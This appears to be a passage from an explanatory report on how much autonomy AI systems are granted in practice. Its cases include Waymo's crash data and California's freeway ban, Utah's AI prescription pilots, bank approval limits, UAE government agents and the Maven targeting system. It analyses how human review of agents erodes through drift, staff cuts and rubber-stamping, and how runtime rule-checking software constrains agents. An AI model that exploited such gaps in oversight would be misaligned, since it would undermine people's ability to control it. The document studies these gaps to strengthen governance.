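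Trucks are some way behind. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with no one in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still did the driving. No regulator had required an observer.

Japan changed its traffic law in April 2023 to allow vehicles without a driver. The first service under the new law ran small electric carts at up to 12 kilometres an hour along a former railway line in the town of Eiheiji. Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since 2021. Britain passed one in 2024 but planned to bring the full licensing system into force only in 2027.

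A driverless Waymo car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote worker, but it still makes the driving decision itself. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, that is roughly level 4, where a person steps in when the agent is stuck. This arrangement works as long as few cars are stuck at once. When a power cut shut off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at the same time that some stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

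### What the crash data settle

Waymo publishes its own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026 in five areas. Its cars had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 on the same kinds of street. Over the whole distance, that is roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020, or 82 percent fewer. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, or 95 percent fewer.

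The human crash rate is partly an estimate because drivers don't report every crash. Waymo adjusts the police count of injury crashes upward, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 percent, which is still large.

The choice of comparison matters more when the results are broken down by city. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. Its cars did only slightly better in San Francisco than in Los Angeles (0.67 against 0.86 injury crashes per million miles). Most of the gap between the two percentages comes from the human drivers, whose estimated crash rate in San Francisco is nearly three times that in Los Angeles. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars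 with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger at junctions than in rear-end crashes. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of the 88 are probably people driving into the back of a Waymo, which no software in the front car can entirely prevent.

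The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human ones. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Its crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had barely started there by 2024, so a handful of crashes could produce that result. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles.

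Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92 percent lower than that of human drivers overall, and 90 percent lower than that of human drivers in recent models. Waymo's involvement makes the comparison less independent, but claims are a useful check because people have a financial reason to file them.

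Together, these sources make it very likely that the cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same streets. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show clearly whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so they would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would still have no deaths about 5 percent of the time by chance, so even a perfect record would be only borderline evidence that they are safer. Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash, though its car did not cause it. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died.

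Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. A billion miles would be enough if the cars are as safe as the injury data suggest, since human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance and a fleet with a fifth of their death rate would cause about 2. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would reach a billion around the start of 2030, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

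Waymo updates its software often, and it pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. The average crash rate is good evidence about how safe the company's cars have been so far, but weaker evidence about the latest release.

### California takes back the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both its public-service and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California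 Freeways*, 2026).

Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collision or injury. It then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

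The reassuring crash figures, including the 82 percent, cover only surface streets, so they don't show how safe the cars are on freeways. Freeways have much higher speeds and fewer of the junctions where the cars do best.

The regulator acted six days after the construction incident, before anyone was hurt. It withdrew only the part of the permission that had led to problems, so the taxis kept running in the cities. The response was much faster than Robodebt's three years, but it depended on the incidents happening in public view, where a bystander filmed one of them. The department had also already seen corrective measures fail, since it cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

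Three cars made the same error in the same place, which is likely when a whole fleet runs nearly the same software. These look like ordinary mistakes rather than alignment failures, since nothing suggests that the cars were pursuing any goal other than completing the trip.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah got around this with a 2024 law that lets a state office suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI system. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes how the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company Doctronic as long as Doctronic kept to its contract. The state doesn't certify that the system is safe. The contract describes the arrangement as a waiver, not an approval, and either side can end it at any time.

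The pilot began in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients prove who they are, photograph the label on their medicine and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The system checks a national prescription database for dose changes, then renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew addictive drugs.

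The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of doctor review for AI prescription renewals. A doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal after the system has issued it. After that, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

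Progress was slower than the headlines suggested. In April a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that this was still true in July, but that the company expected to move beyond this stage soon. So for at least its first six months, the AI best known for prescribing alone didn't meet the first condition for granted autonomy.

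In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended. The board's head said members had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused, saying doctors were still approving everything, and told the board it should have drafted its letter in a public meeting. Perrone adds that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor, although the state says medical professionals reviewed it before the launch.

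Later results are mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with the system in most cases during the first five months, and Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which uses company data that Utah journalists obtained, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety, which would be about 2 percent if they reviewed 600 renewals and about 0.6 percent if they reviewed all 2,317.

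The 97 percent probably makes the system look better than it is, because automation bias can lead doctors to agree out of habit. The reviewer may also be missing the same facts as the system. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results and warned that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state did consider requiring access to patients' health records.

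The price gives the company a strong reason to reach the last stage. The patient pays $4 for a renewal. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal, the review alone costs $5. Reviewing only a 10 percent sample lowers the average to 50 cents per renewal.

In October 2026 Utah let a second company, Nolla Health, go further. Its AI can issue a first prescription for acne, chosen from a short list of creams and gels, without a doctor's visit. The price is $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The new contract forbids the company to limit its liability in its terms of service. Two more companies, Legion and August AI, also have pilots (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment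 expands*).

A new prescription for an acne cream can do little harm, even though it sounds like a bigger step than a renewal. Wrongly renewing a heart drug can put somebody in hospital. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Utah took several medicines off Doctronic's list over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeat.

### What 500 good cases prove

If the doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 500 patients, they can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 0.6 percent. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at 3/n after n independent cases without an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5 percent when np is about 3.

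If a trial records no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases. For 500 cases the limit is 0.6 percent. A system with that error rate would make 600 mistakes in 100,000 prescriptions but would still have a 5 percent chance of a trial with no errors. For the first 100 patients, the only ones whose prescriptions a doctor approves in advance, the limit is 3 percent. The same rule gives the 30 million landings that engineers would have needed to prove automatic landing safe, since 3 divided by one in ten million is 30 million. It is also why a record with no deaths would begin to be evidence of Waymo's safety only after enough driving for three deaths to be expected.

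The rule assumes that the reviewer spots every error. If the reviewer catches only half, 500 cases with no reported errors can only rule out error rates above 1.2 percent. If the reviewer catches 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's paid testers did, that limit rises above 4 percent. Doctors checking acne prescriptions will surely catch a larger share, but nobody knows how much larger, and the calculation depends on it.

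It also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. The first 500 people to try an AI prescriber may be younger and healthier than the next 50,000. If the company updates the model after the 500th patient, the count should in principle start again.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards is a weak way to find rare errors. If a system renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and gets one in 1,000 badly wrong, a 5 percent sample has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of that month's two errors. Over a year, it should catch about one of 24. Complaints from patients and pharmacists would probably reveal more, at least for mistakes with effects that people notice.

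Whether these limits are acceptable depends on the harm, and for acne 0.6 percent is probably acceptable. The acne pilot's success doesn't justify using the same thresholds for blood thinners.

### The eye test that few doctors used

Eight years earlier, in April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised a medical AI, IDx-DR, to make a decision alone. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's surgery. Within minutes, and without a clinician having to look at the photographs, it gives one of two results: send the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in a year.

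Before the regulator approved the software, the company tested a fixed version of it on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics, against thresholds it had agreed in advance. The software detected about 87 percent of the patients with significant disease and cleared about 90 percent of those without it.

The regulator could accept a test that misses one case in eight, which would be unacceptable for an automatic landing, because the disease usually develops over years, the patient comes back in 12 months, and many people with diabetes skip the specialist's examination entirely. A test that misses some cases can find more disease than a more accurate one that many people skip. In a later American trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21, everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way had an examination within six months.

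Yet clinics hardly used it, so the licence apparently didn't remove the largest obstacle. A count of American insurance claims found about 15,000 for tests of this kind by the middle of 2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Insurers had no billing code for the test until 2021. A clinic also has to buy a camera, train somebody to use it and find specialists for the patients it refers, and its own doctors save little time because they weren't reading retinal photographs before.

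### Medical AI elsewhere

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it is confident that nothing is wrong. Everything else goes to a radiologist. Hospitals first run it on old scans, then have a radiologist check its reports, and only then let it report alone. Some British hospitals use DERM, which assesses photographs of suspicious moles and can discharge a patient without a dermatologist reviewing the case.

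Poorer countries had a stronger reason to use medical AI without a clinician. In 2021 the World Health Organization advised that software could replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis, and health programmes in Asia and Africa have used it where no radiologist is available. A positive result leads to a laboratory test, so a false alarm does little harm, but a person whose case is missed can go on infecting others.

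In all these cases, the machine decides whether a person needs to see a clinician and does not treat anyone. China, which has one of the two largest fleets of driverless taxis, bars online clinics from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and Japan's health ministry holds that a doctor must make the final judgement when AI assists a diagnosis. Neither country is generally slow to automate, so a country's attitude to driverless vehicles is a poor guide to its attitude to medical AI.

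### Shortage, law or safety data

Safety data are the weakest explanation for which deployments came first. Waymo was carrying the public in Phoenix in 2020, but its comparison with human drivers over 7.1 million miles didn't appear in a journal until 2024. Utah admitted Doctronic based on a company paper in which the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80 percent of 500 consultations, which doesn't test how well it renews prescriptions. The eye test had the best evidence before its launch but was used very little afterwards. Good data seem to matter less for where a deployment begins than for helping it grow and protecting it after an accident.

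Labour shortages are a better explanation, but an incomplete one, because many more places want these systems than have them. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and Doctronic cited this in its application. Tuberculosis screening also fits the shortage explanation. But many American states are short of doctors, and Utah was the one that let an AI renew prescriptions. Japan needs drivers far more urgently than San Francisco does, but it got carts that move at jogging pace.

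Legal differences separate the cases more clearly, especially within one country. Arizona and Texas required little of companies, and Abu Dhabi's officials wanted the service and could approve it quickly. Utah had a law that let officials waive rules, and its pilot started less than two years after legislators passed that law. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* lists Arizona and Texas as having similar programmes and Wyoming as preparing one, which makes these three states the most likely places for the next AI prescriber.

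Driverless cars needed experienced companies as well as legal permission. Germany had a law for driverless cars in 2021 and Japan in 2023, but neither had a company with years of driverless experience. The United States and China had both, and Abu Dhabi brought in a Chinese company. Local experience may matter less for medical AI, since a start-up can build an AI prescriber on a model that anyone can rent, whereas Waymo's parent began work on its cars in 2009. A small state with a flexible law can then move first without a local industry, though its pilot will also be small. Each week, Doctronic's system received about 60 requests, while Waymo's cars gave more than half a million rides.

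## Deployments that organisations approved themselves: banks, governments and armed forces

Waymo needed California's permission and Doctronic needed Utah's, so outsiders know roughly what their systems may do and how often they fail. A bank usually needs no outside permission to let an AI agent close its money-laundering alerts, and in most countries ministries and armies can also approve their own agents. The public mostly learns about such deployments from announcements, which tend to describe what an agent can do but not what it may do without human approval.

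### Four steps in a bank

Han sets out what the four levels of authority, from assisting to acting alone, mean for several kinds of financial work.

| Level | Credit | Trading | Money-laundering checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Fetches the applicant's credit data | Fetches market data | Gathers evidence about an alert |
| Recommend | Suggests loan terms | Proposes trades | Suggests whether to close the alert |
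| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved | Submits approved orders | Closes or escalates the alert after sign-off |
| Act alone | Approves, refuses or prices the loan | Trades and adapts as the market moves | Monitors accounts and acts on what it finds |

The same model could run in every row of the table, but only the last row meets the test for granted autonomy. The consequences of moving to that row differ by column. A borrower whom an agent wrongly refuses gets a letter and may complain, and a bad trade shows up in the accounts, but a wrongly closed money-laundering alert may never be discovered.

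Suppose a bank gets 100,000 money-laundering alerts a year, nearly all of them false alarms, and an analyst spends 20 minutes on each at $45 an hour. The checks cost $1.5 million a year. An agent that closes 80,000 of the alerts by itself saves $1.2 million. If it is wrong about one in every 1,000 it closes, the bank misses 80 real cases, and the criminals involved won't report the mistakes. Because the saving is easy to measure and the harm is hard to see, banks will probably stop requiring human approval for these decisions early.

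Banks have let narrow statistical models act alone for many years. These models decline suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second, refuse small consumer loans and carry out trades. Under the definition in the first section, such a system is an agent as soon as its score triggers an action. By 2026, agents built on language models seem to have stayed mostly at "recommend" and "act with approval". Han reports that JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard were already deploying groups of cooperating agents for wealth management and for purchases that agents make, but this doesn't show how much authority those agents had.

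The most useful count, now two years old, comes from a survey of financial firms that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. In it, 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. These percentages count uses rather than decisions. A fully autonomous use could be a fraud model that makes decisions on millions of payments a day, while many of the others are office tools that a few people open once a week.

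In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, though each bank remains responsible for controlling whatever the guidance doesn't cover. A bank therefore has to satisfy itself that its agent is safe, and examiners have no common standard to hold it to.

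### How an approval limit drifts

A bank can move from one row of the table to the next through a series of small decisions. Suppose it lets an agent approve business loans of up to $5,000 and requires a signature above that. The agent does well, so every three months a manager raises the limit by half. After two years and eight increases, the agent can approve loans of up to about $128,000 without a signature. The bank's credit committee would probably have asked for a study if somebody had proposed that figure at the start, but each increase was a small change to a system that was working.

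Loans make this worse because the mistakes appear late. A borrower who should have been refused may keep up the payments for a year. By then the limit has risen to about $25,000, and each increase was based on a clean record too short to include the failures.

Joshi and colleagues describe this pattern as one of the main ways control fails at financial firms. A firm installs an agent to support decisions, then relaxes the confirmations and raises the thresholds until it has a high-risk system that it still governs as a cautious pilot. They quote an account of such a case that ends "no one made the decision at all". When a customer later challenges a decision, no team can work out who authorised it, because the product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy. Their description relies on a single account and has no figures, so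 it doesn't show how common the pattern is. But Claude Code's users loosened their controls in a similar way by repeatedly adding standing permissions.

Drift is hard to classify under the test in the first section, which requires that somebody accountable chose the arrangement. It makes sense to count drift as granted autonomy, because somebody chose each increase and the agent now routinely lends $128,000. Otherwise a bank could avoid the label by never discussing the total.

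An agent's behaviour can also change while its limit stays the same. Han points out that the order in which several agents work, and the information each receives, acts as a hidden policy. An engineer who rearranges the agents can change who gets a loan without altering the model or the threshold. Han proposes that an agent's permission should expire whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the stored evidence changes materially, so that the bank has to authorise it again.

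Joshi and colleagues propose software that runs outside the model, checks each action against written rules before it happens, and blocks whatever the rules don't permit. It also records which version of the rules applied to each action. With such a record, a bank could at least trace how a limit rose from $5,000 to $128,000. However, the software is a prototype, and it would enforce a badly raised limit just as it would a sensible one. Restricting who can change the rules would help more, for instance by letting no one below the credit committee raise the limit past double its original level.

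### Agents that shop

Consumers have started to face the same choice as banks. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). These figures don't show how often people let the agents spend money unsupervised.

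It would be reasonable for users to stop checking an agent's small purchases. Confirming an order takes perhaps ten seconds, which is worth 8 cents at $30 an hour. If one order in 200 is wrong and returning it costs the user $10 in time and effort, confirming each order saves at most 5 cents on average. For a $900 flight with no refund, the same error rate costs $4.50 per booking, so the check is worthwhile. A user can usually see both the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake. The person who gives the permission also bears most of the loss, which is rarely true of a bank or a ministry, so shopping is a comparatively safe way for people to learn how far to trust agents.

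Payment companies have begun to build this distinction between prior approval and autonomy within bounds into their systems. Google's protocol for agent payments, announced in September 2025, lets a shopper either sign to approve a particular basket or sign a set of limits in advance, such as a maximum price, within which the agent can buy while the shopper is away.

Banks have been less welcoming, and many block outside agents from their customers' accounts. Their software already looks for automated logins, which criminals use to test stolen passwords, and a customer's agent can look much the same. Liability is another reason. American rules limit customers' losses when a thief takes money electronically, but generally not when someone they gave access to exceeds what they allowed. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person, and a bank has little to gain from being the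 test case.

Banks also have a self-interested reason to block agents. Somebody with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1 percent loses about $780 a year by not moving it to a bank that pays 4 percent. Most people never get round to it, but an agent would, and the bank would lose a cheap deposit. It is hard to tell from outside whether a bank that blocks agents is protecting its customers or itself. Either way, consumer agents will probably get authority over shopping well before they get authority over savings.

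### Half of a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious public plan for AI agents. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The agents would run operational workflows "without human intervention", according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI to take over half of UAE public sector*. The UAE government's portal page *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) gives 2028 as the deadline and describes systems that will "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks".

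The first results were more modest. In May the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as helpers: the procurement agent supports the buying team, and the customer-service agent finds information for staff while they deal with the public. Such work counts as assisting or recommending on Han's scale. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), citing the state news agency, reported that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was also running about 140 AI assistants at the time. In June the government announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies would develop agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*.

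Citizens will use the programme through Mira, an assistant due to be available to all users of federal services from March 2027. The Cabinet approved the plan, a shared technical platform and a strategy for the whole project on 25 November, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. People applying for a permit will be able to describe what they need in ordinary language, and the agent will identify the service, gather the documents the government already holds and deal with the departments involved.

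#### Which tasks the agents may do

A UAE federal decree-law lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions without amending each of the laws they work under, Al Amir reported in December 2026 in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. But an AI system can't exercise a discretionary power. Where a decision calls for one, the system may only analyse and recommend, much as under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act.

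The decree-law also requires each body to classify a system's risks before and during its use, and to match human oversight to those risks and to the system's autonomy. The Cabinet still has to issue the detailed regulations. Officials can learn a more practical method from ADGM Academy, a training institute in Abu Dhabi's financial centre. Its course teaches them to break a service into steps and label each one as suitable for automation, for a person with AI help, or for a person only.

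A design guide for federal services, published in August, also requires the agent to explain the steps and get the user's agreement before it takes any action, according to Al Bayan's *الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية* (2026). If something unusual happens, it must pass the case to a specialist along with everything done so far, so that the user doesn't have to start again. Users must also be able to ask questions, correct errors and object to the result.

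That sounds like prior approval, but it comes from the customer, not an official. A mother who lets the agent apply for a benefit hasn't agreed to a refusal. The rule prevents the agent from filing things that nobody wanted, but does little about wrong decisions on what people did want. *Human-centric AI* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine *The Week*, discusses such decisions, with the examples of an agent that cancels a benefit or denies a pension. In the Emirates, the protections against them are the ban on discretionary decisions, the duty to tell people when AI played a substantive role, and the existing rights of appeal.

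The number of cases matters here too. The country's main housing programme has issued about 75,000 support decisions since 1999, worth over 54 billion dirhams, or roughly $200,000 each. That is fewer than 3,000 a year, so about three full-time officials could spend two hours checking each one. A government has no economic reason to remove people from decisions like these, however good the agents become. The case for autonomy is much stronger for the huge number of small steps around them, such as checking that a form is complete.

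#### What the targets measure

The Cabinet's strategy counts operations, services and procedures that agents "support". A service in which an agent fills in the form would count the same as one in which it decides the outcome. The government could therefore reach 50 percent without giving agents much autonomy, and a lower percentage would not necessarily mean they had less.

Some of the other targets are hard to interpret. In May the minister in charge promised a tenfold increase in the speed of complex decisions and a 100 percent improvement in their accuracy. If officials currently decide 80 percent of cases correctly, accuracy can't double. Perhaps the minister meant that nearly all errors would disappear, but to measure that the government would have to know its present error rate, and it hasn't published one.

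One supplier claims that its AI processes two million decisions a day within the Emirati government (The National, 2026). In a country of about 11 million people, that would be one decision a day for every five or six residents. Most of these must be minor, such as reading a document or sending it to the right office, and it is impossible to tell from the total how many mattered.

Other governments are going more slowly. Since 2019 a Canadian directive has required a person to make the final decision where an automated system could seriously affect people's rights, health or finances. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* now covers agents as well. In September 2026 officials from several countries wrote in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The Emirates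 may be an example, since it announced its target in April and the decree-law followed in December.

### "Untenable" at the Agriculture Department

The Emirati plan came from the top of a rich government, while a similar argument in the United States has come from lower down and was prompted by staff shortages. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that the department no longer had the staff or contractors to keep a person involved in AI tasks. More than 15,000 of its roughly 100,000 employees had accepted offers to leave in 2025. Rojas wanted the tools to do the work and then report back, so that people would review it afterwards.

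His conditions were that an agent should have a minimal role and minimal privileges. It should run without a person only if the agency has a very good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks, and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency should also monitor the agents continuously. He thought suppliers had to improve their products, and he called for national regulation, comparing AI with railways and nuclear power.

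These conditions are sensible and fit the break-even calculation. Cutting staff makes each review more expensive without making the agent safer, so an agency that stops reviewing should first reduce the harm that one error can do. Narrow privileges achieve that for network security, since an agent that can only restart a server can't leak the payroll. They achieve less for decisions about the public, because the permitted action can itself cause harm, as when an agent that is only allowed to refuse farm loans refuses the wrong ones.

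Rojas was speaking for himself, about IT, and his remark doesn't show that the department had stopped requiring approval anywhere. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people involved. He compared leaving them out to giving a child a gun and said that whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences. Staff at the two agencies have the same employer and work under much the same law, so the disagreement probably has more to do with the agencies' work and staffing.

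A staff cut can also remove human approval without anyone proposing to remove it. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and an office has ten reviewers, who can each check 200. If four of them leave, the remaining six can check 1,200 properly and let a backlog grow by 800 a day, or they can spend a minute and a half on each decision instead of nearly two and a half. With the second option every decision is still signed, so it is harder for an outsider to detect.

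American agencies must publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, which is more than most governments do. But the inventories list systems without counting decisions, and they leave out the armed forces' combat systems.

### Defending networks in seconds

Speed is the oldest reason to let a machine act alone, and for AI agents it applies most clearly to network defence. An intruder who gets into one computer tries to reach others before anybody notices. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that this took 48 minutes on average in 2024 and 51 seconds in the fastest case. An analyst who needed five minutes to read an alert and approve a response would be in time to stop the average intruder but not the fastest.

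The argument therefore supports autonomy for actions that do little harm if mistaken and are quick and easy to reverse. If an agent wrongly disconnects a laptop, somebody loses an hour's work, but disconnecting a hospital's records system could be worse than the intrusion. A sensible rule would let an agent isolate ordinary machines at once and require a person's approval for critical ones, even though attackers want the critical ones most. No rule fully solves this problem. The best choice for critical machines depends on how often the agent is wrong, and defenders seldom publish their false alarms.

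Security agencies have tried to set some limits on AI agents, but their guidance is voluntary and involves no licensing. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint advice (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Joshi and colleagues report that it recommends checking every action as the agent takes it, not only when the agent starts up, and keeping a lasting record of what the agent did and on whose authority. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on using agents in cyber defence (Digital Policy Alert, *Signals Directorate published guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems*, 2026).

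Checking every action against written rules needn't slow an agent down. In the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, a check took under 10 milliseconds. The rules can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must then notify the head of security by a deadline, and an alarm goes off if it doesn't. This doesn't restore prior approval, but a person hears about the action while it may still be possible to undo it.

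### Maven and the school in Minab

Armed forces also justify using AI by its speed. This argument is hard to rebut for missile defence, but much weaker for most of what AI did in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

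One of the strikes hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is still disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

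Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). Outsiders have little chance of finding out if the model's supplier can't. The public accounts describe bad data and people who trusted it, and nothing in them suggests an alignment failure.

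If a person approved each strike, Maven was at the second of Han's levels and doesn't meet the test for granted autonomy. But the pace raises doubts about how carefully the targets were checked. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a team needs an hour to check a target properly, checking them all in a day would take about 42 teams working around the clock. American forces may have had that many, and they may have checked much of the list before the war started. Outsiders can't tell whether the approvals were careful or a formality without knowing how many people checked the targets, and for how long.

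The school was a fixed target, so the attackers could have spent another hour getting fresh photographs of it with little disadvantage. They needed speed only because commanders had chosen to hit so many places at once, whereas an incoming warhead forces defenders to act quickly. Military spokesmen have every reason to blur the two situations, because the case for speed is stronger when a warhead is incoming.

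American policy leaves the decision to deploy autonomous weapons largely to the armed forces. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each shot. Some weapons also need a kind of licence, which the Pentagon grants itself. Senior officials review these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent.

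International rules are some way off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Rules about who must approve a strike would also fit Maven poorly, because a person apparently gave approval there.

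### Too many decisions for the people who are left

Only one of these cases involves staff cuts. The Emirates are training all 80,000 federal employees and say they want them to produce as much as 800,000 would, but this has much the same effect on review as a cut. If an office's output rises tenfold, an official who used to check 200 decisions a day must check 2,000, with about 14 seconds for each. An agent that works faster than its reviewers creates a shortage of reviewers, which a government pleased with the extra output may not notice. Maven's list of targets and the money-laundering alerts raise the same problem.

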